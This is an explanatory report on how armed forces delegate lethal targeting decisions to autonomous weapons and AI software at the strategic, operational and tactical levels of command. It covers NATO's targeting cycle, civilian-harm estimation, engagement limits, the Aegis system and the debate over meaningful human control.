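# Delegating Lethal Targeting Decisions to Autonomous Weapons Across Levels of Command

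## Autonomous weapons, targeting decisions and levels of command

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have used autonomous guns since the early 1980s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles in places with few civilians. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) are now extending the use of autonomous weapons to more kinds of target and terrain. Meanwhile, headquarters have begun to use AI to sift intelligence and propose targets. Armed forces are therefore delegating parts of the decision to kill to machines at several levels of command at once, and identifying which part has been delegated at which level takes some care.

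In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), human operators still picked the final groups of targets on their screens. But each drone could use AI to correct its course after losing the pilot's radio signal, recognise and rank targets with its own image-recognition software, and detonate on impact.

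That attack involved several decisions. Somebody had to decide that Russian airfields and what stood on them counted as targets. Somebody also had to decide where and when the drones could use force, which meant choosing the airfields and the day. The operators then chose what to hit. Another decision was whether to stop. A pilot can steer a drone away only while the link works. Once it is lost, the software controls the rest of the attack.

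"The decision to kill" is shorthand for several decisions, which different people make at different times, some long before a weapon is launched. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy report, compares the sequence to an iceberg, with the weapon's launch as the visible tip and the earlier critical decisions underwater. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, make a similar distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. In their account, a government first decides to start an operation, commanders and their staffs then decide what to attack, and only after that does someone use a particular weapon, autonomous or otherwise.

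### Levels of command, and doctrine

Most major armed forces recognise three levels of command. Strategic command turns a political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into tasks for particular forces, and its headquarters draw up the campaign plans and target lists. Tactical command directs the units, crews and weapons that fight the enemy. If a government wants to stop air raids on its cities, for example, strategic command might set the objective of wearing down the enemy's bombers. An operational headquarters would then decide which airfields to hit, in what order and with which forces, and a tactical unit would fly the drones.

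Doctrine is the body of standing principles and policy, written before any operation, on how a force fights and what it may delegate. It binds all three levels of command. The main American policy on these weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), directs the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, to develop joint doctrine for autonomous weapons. It also directs the commanders who run operations to use the weapons in keeping with the weapons' doctrine, training and testing. If doctrine requires an operator to approve every attack, that requirement applies to both the general planning the campaign and the crew launching the drone.

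### The targeting cycle

Militaries turn political aims into attacks through the targeting cycle, the repeated process of choosing, checking, approving, attacking and assessing targets. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) follows a target through NATO's version of the cycle and shows that selecting a target involves more than a single decision by one person.

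The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, first decides which sets of targets planners may consider, and the commander issues guidance. Analysts then identify, locate and describe potential targets, assess what each contributes to the enemy's operations, and put those that meet the standard on a candidate list. Reviewers check how accurate and current the intelligence is, and then whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement (the orders on when, where and against whom a force may fight) permit an attack. Some targets are placed on a restricted list or a no-strike list. Staff rank the rest, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and send an approved, prioritised list to the forces that will carry out the strikes. Before firing, the crew must positively identify the target, that is, satisfy itself that it is the one on the list.

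All of this takes time, which is why NATO calls it deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with whatever turns up too late for the lists, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a shed. The same kinds of test apply, but people run through them faster and with less detail. The usual shorthand for the steps is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess:

- **Find:** detect a possible target in surveillance or other intelligence.
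- **Fix:** establish exactly where it is.
- **Track:** follow it while the decision is pending.
- **Target:** weigh its value and choose a weapon and the effect wanted.
- **Engage:** attack.
- **Assess:** check what the attack did.

NATO's version adds "exploit" before the last step. Soldiers also call the sequence the kill chain, because a failure at any step stops the whole process.

In principle, a force could delegate each of these activities to a machine. In practice, Sari finds automation at every stage of the cycle but no system that runs the whole cycle. A weapon that "selects its own targets" almost always selects from a set of targets that people have already narrowed.

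### What makes a weapon autonomous

The directive defines autonomy by which functions the weapon and the operator each perform, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator. Selecting means picking out an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can still search for, track and identify targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to them, as long as a person chooses the targets.

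Whether the operator or the weapon has selected a target depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The U.S. Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and expressly excludes a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of that model has therefore left the selection to the drone. The distinction is less clear in a moving battle. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or how the drones would know which tanks belonged to the original group.

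People outside the Pentagon more often talk about a loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack, a person *on* the loop can stop attacks under way, and a person *out of* the loop can do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, pairs these with semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons, respectively. The pairing is useful, but it misleadingly separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones. The directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can pick a target and fire without input from the crew, even if the crew can override them.

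Five familiar weapons show how the categories work, and where they strain.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the particular target | Category under the directive | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Nobody; the victim sets it off | Outside the directive | Out of the loop, in effect |
| Phalanx ship's gun | The gun's radar and computer | Autonomous, operator-supervised | On the loop |
| Homing missile | The crew, before launch | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
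| Harpy loitering munition | The munition | Autonomous | Out of the loop |
| Drone locked on to an operator's target | The operator | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |

The directive excludes mines by name, although a mine might meet the definition if read literally, since it attacks without further human action once a soldier has armed it. One reason to treat mines separately is that a mine typically just reacts to pressure or proximity. It applies no criteria and compares no candidates, so it is hard to say that it selects anything. Mines also have their own treaty rules.

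The Phalanx, in service with the US Navy since 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It appears autonomous, but according to Sari, the United Kingdom took the view in 2018 that the gun detects targets using parameters its controller has specified and cannot both detect and select them on its own reasoning. On this view, the selection happened when someone set the parameters. The disagreement is entirely about what "select" means, since the gun's behaviour is the same under either interpretation.

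A homing missile is semi-autonomous, but some find their target only after launch. The directive includes these in the category if crews fire them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. If the search area is wide enough for the seeker to lock on to any member of a class, the same missile starts to become an autonomous weapon. Being "in the loop" means that a person approves the shot, and does not necessarily mean that anyone can call the missile back.

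The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks any match without further human confirmation. The munition selects which radar to attack within the area and target type that people have chosen. It has been able to do this since the early 1990s, so weapons that are autonomous in the directive's sense have existed for at least three decades.

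Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were not autonomous weapons. An operator flew the munition and selected the target, and the guidance system took over for the final dive, holding to that target even if the link failed. Spiderweb's drones belong in the same category as long as they kept to the groups their operators had picked. If one had lost its signal and gone after something outside its group, the same hardware would have been acting as an autonomous weapon.

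Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous therefore depends on how it is used as well as on what it can do. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described operators making the final call on each target. That procedure makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Because the classification depends on use, it is also hard to tell afterwards what happened in a given attack. A UN panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions, reportedly used in Libya in 2020, as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Some analysts concluded that the munitions had hunted retreating fighters without human control, but the manufacturer disputes this.

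States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The closest they have come is a text that a UN expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries backed the text. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had called the draft a "workable and principled definition". Horowitz and Kahn, at the Council on Foreign Relations, are more guarded, saying that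 the negotiators have characterised these weapons but "not yet" defined them.

The text is not yet binding. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed only to more talks, which aim to produce rules by 2028 (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, points out that even the legal status of the instrument under discussion is unsettled. Still, most of the competing definitions share the directive's core, the ability to select and engage targets without a human, and its wording is adequate as a working definition.

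### Where a machine can take over a decision

Software on the weapon itself can take over a targeting decision by comparing sensor data with a stored description of the target and selecting the particular object to attack. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly carry out this whole process when jamming has cut off radio control. Because a munition has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, Sari expects weapons to take over mainly the last steps of the targeting cycle, matching and confirming, for the foreseeable future.

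Command software is used at higher levels of command, often the operational level. The Pentagon's Project Maven runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures to detect and classify objects. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks phone, imagery and location data before it alerts an analyst, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a given address. This software does not fire weapons, and whether it could count as part of one is disputed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that the UN text's loose phrase "operating together" could cover parts of such networks. A person decides what to do with the output, though in some cases the decision can amount to only confirming what is on the screen.

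The third place is in the limits that people set beforehand on the type of target, the area, the hours and the number of attacks. It is easy to overlook because no machine appears to be deciding anything. A commander who sets such limits makes a decision about objects that nobody has yet seen, and leaves the machine to apply it. Stopping can work the same way. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or return to an operator for more input, so the software carries out the decision to stop on terms that a person set earlier. Mistakes can also be made beforehand, as when somebody enters the wrong signature in a Harpy's library before launch and the munition carries out the error.

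## How authority to strike passes down the chain of command

NATO calls the power to approve attacks target engagement authority. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, a commander who holds this authority may delegate it if the rules of the operation permit, after considering the type of target, the risk, the weapon and the likely harm to civilians. An annex to the operation plan records who holds what authority. The doctrine favours delegating control as low as is reasonably possible, so junior commanders can approve many attacks and refer riskier ones to their superiors.

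Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack, within the limits set by the rules of engagement. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council approves these rules, which can be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser. For example, a captain with authority over artillery strikes could not order one on a bridge that the rules protect, even if the law permitted it.

### A planned strike

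Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has spoken with more than 50 military practitioners about targeting, describes a routine planned strike in the 2018 ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons*. An F-16 fighter has to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, through cloud and heavy rain. This looks like a clear case of human control because a pilot in the cockpit releases the bombs.

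Most of the decisions come before the pilot's, in the early steps of the targeting cycle. Ekelhof (2018) traces them from the top in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. The North Atlantic Council gives guidance that is often broad and vague, and it approves target sets that can be as wide as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns these into objectives and tasks. No one needs to have a specific compound in mind at this stage.

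Analysts may study the enemy's forces for many months before they identify a target, such as a compound that houses the headquarters directing the air defences. Legal advisers should take part from the beginning, and they can ask for more intelligence to judge whether a target is lawful. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to make such advisers available to commanders, as Digital Watch points out. The advisers' role is only to advise, and the commander remains responsible for the decision.

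Once the target has passed its intelligence and legal checks, specialists recommend a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A board then considers the case. It typically includes legal and political advisers, along with representatives of the participating countries and of the land, sea, air and special operations forces. The commander can approve the target, reject it, or suspend it until better intelligence arrives. In NATO doctrine, the resulting list of approved targets is a formal order to attack them.

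A second chain of authority runs through each country's government. A national representative at the headquarters checks whether a target falls within the limits the government has set, and refers the decision to the government if it doesn't. The country that owns the F-16 can therefore decline a strike that the NATO commander has approved.

The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended bombs, the civilian-harm estimate and the weather forecast. The flight is mostly navigation. When the aircraft comes within range, a computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates. In this weather the pilot will probably never see the compound, and the pilot does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law during the flight. Because the expected civilian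 harm is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval in flight.

### Estimating civilian harm

That low estimate comes from a procedure that NATO borrows from the United States. Its 2015 version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, starts with positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object at a given place is a valid military target. Evidence can include a visual sighting, electronic signals or biometric data. Staff need positive identification both while developing the target and just before the attack. If nobody has identified the target, the estimate stops.

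Otherwise the analyst draws a zone around the target, sized to the weapon's effects and its likely error, and looks for homes, schools and other protected objects inside it. If the zone is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. If it isn't, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next of five levels, where tighter restrictions on the attack generally make the zone smaller. Level 1 allows for almost any conventional American weapon. Level 4 usually requires the bomb to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. At level 5 the analyst estimates how many civilians the attack will kill or injure.

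Under the 2015 rules, the casualty estimate could change who made the decision to strike. The president or the secretary of defense could set a casualty cut-off for an operation, and if neither did, regional commanders could set one. If the cut-off was five and the estimate was eight, the target became "5-High" and needed review at a higher level. Even when the estimate was under the cut-off, the commander still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive compared with the military advantage, which would make the attack unlawful.

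The US military dropped the civilian casualty cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued in Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous. It still trains analysts in a 40-hour course based on a 2024 edition of the instruction (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026). NATO's doctrine has an explicit ceiling, with the Council authorising a level of collateral damage for each operation. Commanders delegate lower levels to their subordinates, and refer any target whose expected damage exceeds their own level to someone with more authority.

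Other thresholds use words instead of numbers. The Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require 'near certainty' of target ID* describes earlier American rules for counter-terrorism strikes abroad, which required "near certainty" that no non-combatant would be hurt, except in extraordinary circumstances. A strike on a high-value target went to the president for a decision only if the person was a US citizen or the heads of the agencies disagreed.

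None of these thresholds can correct a mistake about what the target is. The American method of estimating collateral damage takes the target's identity as given, yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody could predict.

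### A strike on a target that appears during the operation

Suppose instead that a surveillance drone spots a mobile missile launcher leaving a warehouse while the F-16 is already in the air. The launcher may be gone in ten minutes. It might already be on a target list, as something analysts knew about but couldn't locate. If it is unexpected, staff have to run the usual checks on the spot and then divert an aircraft.

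This is possible because commanders have largely decided beforehand who may approve a strike. The plan's annex lists who may approve attacks on time-sensitive targets, which are fleeting, important targets that the joint force commander has singled out. Commanders may accept more risk to hit them. The head of the air or land forces can also designate urgent targets that matter at the tactical level. So the officer who approves the strike on the launcher may be several ranks below the one who approved the strike on the compound.

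The civilian-harm estimate is also shorter. A controller on the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew can make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called field estimates a degraded mode that creates more risk, and required that someone in the approval chain be a certified analyst. Field estimates normally exclude the level 4 techniques. If there are houses near the launcher and the simpler methods can't rule out harm to them, the crew may have to refer the decision up the chain of command and risk losing the target.

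Pilots often know less in a dynamic strike than in a planned one, even though dynamic strikes involve less planning. Ekelhof reports in the ICRC post that pilots on dynamic missions get only the information they need to attack effectively, and sometimes do not know what type of target they are hitting. The controller or the operations centre may have that information instead.

Troops in direct contact with the enemy may not have time even for this. NATO treats such fighting separately, as combat engagement, and individuals keep their right of self-defence. Air defence crews work under still broader advance permission. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece, explains their three standing orders. "Weapons hold" means firing only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" permits fire at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" permits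 fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The piece proposes using the same orders for autonomous weapons, with "tight" or "free" for warships in the Taiwan Strait and "hold" in a crowded city. One advantage is that a named commander would be responsible for each choice. But the orders set a standard of identification that the recipient must be able to meet, so "weapons tight" meaningfully restricts a machine only if it can reliably tell what is hostile.

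### Mission command and the limits of the analogy

In mission command, commanders give subordinates an aim and let them choose the method. This depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which lets subordinates act without further orders when the plan goes wrong. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College, liken mission command to using an autonomous system, which they compare to a platoon of Marines. The platoon can choose how to carry out its mission within the limits of the law, the rules of engagement and its standing orders. An autonomous system also has some freedom within limits that people have set.

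Commanders do not watch every shot a platoon fires, yet they are still considered in control of it. The comparison with an autonomous weapon is accurate to that extent, but a platoon's obedience to its limits is only part of why a commander can trust it with so much freedom.

A lieutenant's platoon might be ordered to stop trucks on a road because they are supplying enemy troops in a nearby town. Before leaving, the lieutenant can ask what to do about trucks carrying food for civilians, which may reveal a gap in the order. If the enemy abandons the town overnight, the lieutenant can see that stopping trucks no longer serves any purpose, and can radio for new instructions or hold fire. A weapon programmed to attack trucks on that road would keep attacking them, because its programming includes the task but not the reason for it.

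The lieutenant can also refuse. Soldiers must not carry out clearly unlawful orders, and NATO doctrine calls for cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Ekelhof gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre and then move out, with local people moving back in within a week. A soldier who sees patients at the windows can stop the attack. An autonomous weapon can also break off, but only under conditions that somebody set beforehand, and it cannot refuse the order itself.

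However, human subordinates often fail to use these abilities, because they are frightened, tired or obedient, or because, like the F-16 pilot, they can't see anything that would make them hesitate. The difference may also not be permanent, since AI models that work with language can already query or decline an instruction, but it does apply to a munition such as the Harpy. In 2018 the British defence ministry, which Cherry and Johnson quote, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a definition few weapons now in service would meet.

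A commander can give a platoon loose instructions because the soldiers will notice when those instructions stop making sense. If a weapon cannot detect this, the commander has to anticipate more of the situations it might encounter and set tighter limits on what it may do.

### Ekelhof's case for distributed control

Ekelhof thinks control over a strike is "distributed" over many people, and sometimes machines, throughout the targeting cycle. The F-16 pilot operates the weapon but knows the target only from a briefing. People at a headquarters chose the compound, checked the intelligence, estimated the harm and approved the strike, some of them before anyone had picked a weapon. Diplomats and campaigners often discuss these questions in terms of "meaningful human control", and usually look for it in the relationship between a weapon and its operator, which Ekelhof thinks is the wrong place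 to look.

If that is right, putting autonomy into a weapon may remove less human control than it seems, since people still make the earlier decisions. Software in an intelligence office may remove more, because it can shape which targets reach the commander. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work. Ekelhof also cites Center for Naval Analyses research on American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not just the aircraft.

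The argument is persuasive about the pilot but less persuasive as a defence of autonomous weapons, because in the F-16 case somebody had judged that particular compound. When a weapon searches an area for a type of vehicle, the people at headquarters may have judged only the type and the area. People can control much of the process without anyone having considered the object that the weapon destroys.

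This is the main worry of those who want control over each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with introducing the idea to the debate as a proposed legal requirement for individual attacks. Article 36 holds that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. The F-16 pilot may also fail that standard. Spreading control more widely could make the problem worse, because the analyst relies on the lawyer to catch mistakes, the lawyer relies on the analyst's facts, and the pilot relies on both. Ekelhof concedes that the process is prone to error, that each decision limits later ones, and that poorly planned automation could lead to a lack of accountability.

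Defenders of the broader view reply that concentrating on the operator makes it too easy for others to escape responsibility. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* imagines an autonomous weapon killing six non-combatants, after which the public asks only whether its operator was in control, and not about the designers or the planner who authorised the weapon for the area. A contributor to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human control has always consisted of layers of "systems, processes, and doctrines", and that a weapon which cannot comply with them is impermissible. Ekelhof would keep meaningful human control as a threshold for acceptable conduct, but apply it to the military organisation as a whole.

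These replies show that more people should answer for a strike, but they don't ensure that any of those people has judged the actual target. In the planned strike on the compound, the approval procedure ensures this because a named commander approves a named place, using intelligence that others have checked. To meet the objection, a distributed system that includes autonomous weapons would need an equivalent, either a person who confirms each target or limits so narrow that approving them amounts to approving the target.

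### Who decides what, and what software could take over

The table below separates decisions that people often lump together. "Can pass to software" refers to what is technically feasible, which may be more than law or policy allows. Some of the transfer to software happened long ago. Ekelhof, for instance, describes programs that help staff choose weapons and estimate collateral damage.

| Decision | Level of command | Who holds it today | Can it pass to software? |
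|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fight, and for what aim | Strategic | Governments; in NATO, the North Atlantic Council | No; software can only inform it |
| Rules of engagement and permitted civilian harm | Strategic, with tighter limits added below | Governments and senior commanders | No, though software can apply some of the limits |
| Which objects to propose as targets | Operational | Intelligence and targeting staff | Largely |
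| How many civilians an attack may harm | Operational; tactical in urgent cases | Certified analysts; controllers or aircrew in the field | The calculation can |
| Whether that harm would be excessive | Operational or tactical; higher above set thresholds | The commander with engagement authority | Software can advise, but the commander must judge |
| Whether to attack a planned target | Operational; higher for sensitive targets | The joint force commander, subject to national approval | Software can recommend |
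| Whether to attack a target that has just appeared | Usually tactical | A commander or crew with delegated authority | Yes, within limits set in advance |
| Whether the object in view is the intended target | Tactical | The crew, a controller or the operations centre | Yes, as far as its recognition is reliable |
| When to release the weapon | Tactical | The crew, often on a computer's suggestion | Yes |
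| Whether to call off the attack | Any level, while the weapon can still respond | Commanders and crew | Only on grounds that somebody foresaw |

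## Turning a commander's order into limits on a weapon

Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep fuel and ammunition from reaching enemy troops before an attack on Friday. A patrol could follow that order more or less as given, but a loitering munition has no sensor that can detect whether supplies are meant for those troops. Staff have to translate the order's purpose into conditions that a camera, a clock and a navigation system can measure. The results are engagement limits, the bounds that people set on a weapon before launch.

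*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes such a mission. Munitions circle over the enemy's main supply route and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier, during hours that fit the planned offensive. "Three or more vehicles" is a proxy for a convoy, which is itself a proxy for enemy supplies. Each proxy is easier for the machine to check, but it also includes cases the commander never meant, such as three families driving away from the fighting together.

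### From the order to the limits

A headquarters first chooses a type of target from those that political leaders and senior commanders allow. Engineers and intelligence staff express it as a profile, a stored description that the weapon can compare with its sensor data. The Harpy's profile is a library of hostile radar signals, and the signal it detects is what makes the radar a target. Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. That weapon's profile consists of visual features correlated with being, for example, a mobile rocket launcher, so a match is only as reliable as the correlation.

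Planners next limit the weapon's area by drawing a box on the map and excluding places such as town centres. Sometimes the whole box is a target. In a 2018 paper that Deveraux quotes, the US delegation to the UN talks described a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex and compared it to artillery fire on the same ground. Approving a box like that is close to approving the target itself, unlike approving a box over a stretch of public road.

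The commander then sets the hours when the weapon may attack, usually to fit a phase of the operation, and the number of attacks it may make. If each munition has one warhead, the number of munitions launched is the maximum number of attacks.

The required recognition confidence is the minimum score an object must get from the recognition software before the weapon treats it as a match. Armed forces state their standards of certainty in words, which vary by country. According to Sari, Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Converting these standards into a score is awkward because a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the object is a lawful target.

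The right threshold may also change from mission to mission. Deveraux would require high certainty for a planned attack where civilians might be present, and less when the enemy is overrunning a position. Sari likewise thinks it is wrong to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the danger of a mistake.

That leaves protected objects and the conditions for aborting. Staff can enter protected objects as places or kinds of object to avoid. The Harpy uses a simple abort condition and breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

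| Limit | Who sets it | What it controls | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Headquarters choose the category; engineers and intelligence staff build the profile | What counts as a match | Whether this particular object still has a military use, or its crew is surrendering |
| Area | The headquarters planning the mission; higher command may exclude places | Where the weapon may search and attack | Who has moved in since |
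| Time window | The mission commander | When the weapon may attack | That the reason for attacking has ended early |
| Number of attacks | The mission commander, within the munitions available | The most damage the mission can do | Which of the attacks are mistakes |
| Recognition confidence | Policy sets the standard; engineers and commanders turn it into a setting | How close a match must be | Whether a close match is a lawful target |
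| Protected objects | Intelligence staff and legal advisers | What the weapon must avoid | A clinic that opened yesterday |
| Abort conditions | Engineers determine what the weapon can detect; the commander chooses among the options | When the weapon breaks off | A reason to stop that nobody foresaw |

### Surrender, wounds and changed purposes

Surrender is hard to write into a limit because recognising it requires judging what people intend by their actions, often within a few seconds. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant" and that autonomous weapons will struggle to tell whether an enemy is retreating, surrendering or too badly wounded to be a threat. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, accepts that in some kinds of warfare the conventions of surrender are clear enough for a machine to recognise,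 and that in some roles surrender rarely comes up.

Deveraux considers forbidding attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. That would remove many of the difficult cases, but armoured vehicles have people in them too. A crew may have climbed out with their hands up, or a vehicle that carried ammunition forward in the morning may be carrying wounded soldiers back in the evening. In either case, the vehicle can still match its profile just as well from above.

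A change in military purpose may be even harder for a sensor to detect. If the enemy troops withdraw early, attacking the fuel trucks may still be lawful, but the advantage the commander weighed against the risk to civilians has shrunk or disappeared.

Sari argues that nobody can complete that weighing before launch, because the expected harm depends on where the actual target is and what surrounds it. There are three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and needs a radio link. The software can make the judgement itself, which almost everyone agrees is beyond current AI. Or the weapon can abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which requires less advanced technology but rules out many attacks. For a munition out of contact, only the last option looks practical at present. This adds one more abort condition,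 and it works only if the weapon can detect the civilians.

### The older model: Aegis

Navies have been writing limits of this kind for decades. American warships defend themselves against aircraft and missiles with the Aegis combat system, which the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes as a single design "from detection to kill". Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once. A crew facing a large missile attack would not have time to consider each missile from scratch, so officers make some of the decisions in advance.

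A ship's crew turns a commander's order into limits on a weapon by entering "doctrine statements" into the ship's computer. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, describes these as if-then rules about the objects that the radar is tracking. The rules can refer to an object's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, its identity, its answer to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. For example, a rule might have the system treat an unidentified object as a threat if it is flying fast towards the ship, is already close and gives no friendly reply. Before a deployment, the crew writes rules to suit the likely threats in the region. They should update the rules when the ship moves to another region.

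Officers also choose how automatic the response will be. Aegis can detect a threat, select a weapon and fire without human input while operators watch, ready to override it. The US Navy normally involves a person before the system fires. The doctrine statements its crews write include a pause before firing, and a switch with a physical key can disable the missile launchers. By custom, the ship's commanding officer decides whether to fire.

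"Doctrine" therefore has two meanings on the same ship. It can mean policy for a whole force, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons or the US Navy's insistence on a human decision before firing. It can also mean a doctrine statement, which is a rule in one ship's computer that the crew can rewrite, such as the programmed pause.

Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire by itself. Part of the reason was that they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. Each rule may be easy to read on its own, but what matters is what the system does when several apply at once. (Radar also produces false contacts, especially near coasts, and because the error rate is classified, outsiders can't tell how far the distrust is justified.)

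The same difficulty can arise with the limits on a munition. Suppose one rule requires it to stay with a target once it has chosen one, and another requires it to keep out of the area around a hospital. If the target drives towards the hospital, someone must have decided beforehand which rule takes priority.

Aegis also has advantages that a munition over a road lacks. Speed and altitude largely distinguish an incoming missile from other traffic, and a missile cannot surrender. The people who write the rules sail with the weapon, can see its sensor data and can change the rules during the voyage.

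### How the choice of place changes the error rate

Some earlier weapons avoided the wrong targets largely because of where they were used. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes several in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. CAPTOR, a mine that the United States fielded in 1979, sat in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Its software ignored surface ships. Friendly submarines knew where the mines were, and there were no civilian objects at that depth, so even a mine with fairly crude recognition software would have had few chances to hit something civilian.

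A simple calculation shows how much this matters on land. Suppose a search box holds 6 military vehicles and 30 civilian ones. The weapon's recogniser, the software that compares each vehicle with the profile, catches 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly accepts 2% of the civilian ones. The expected numbers of attacks are:

- **Right:** 6 × 0.90 = 5.4
- **Wrong:** 30 × 0.02 = 0.6

That makes 6 attacks, of which 10% are wrong. If the commander moves the box to a busier road with 150 civilian vehicles and the same 6 military ones, the right attacks stay at 5.4, but the wrong ones rise to 150 × 0.02 = 3, or about 36% of the 8.4 attacks. The commander's choice of place has more than tripled the share of attacks that are wrong, although the software is the same.

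| Vehicles in the box | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 military, 30 civilian | 5.4 | 0.6 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 military, 150 civilian | 5.4 | 3.0 | 36% | 95% |
| 6 military, 150 civilian, stricter setting | 4.2 | 0.75 | 15% | 53% |
| 0 military, 30 civilian | 0 | 0.6 | 100% | 45% |

The third row uses a hypothetical stricter setting, which correctly identifies 70% of military vehicles and wrongly accepts 0.5% of civilian ones. If a commander demands this higher confidence, wrong attacks on the busy road fall by three quarters, but the weapon also misses more of the vehicles it was sent to destroy.

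The calculation assumes that the weapon observes every vehicle once, attacks everything it accepts and never runs out of ammunition. It also assumes that the recogniser is equally accurate on both roads and that its errors are independent, so a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next more likely.

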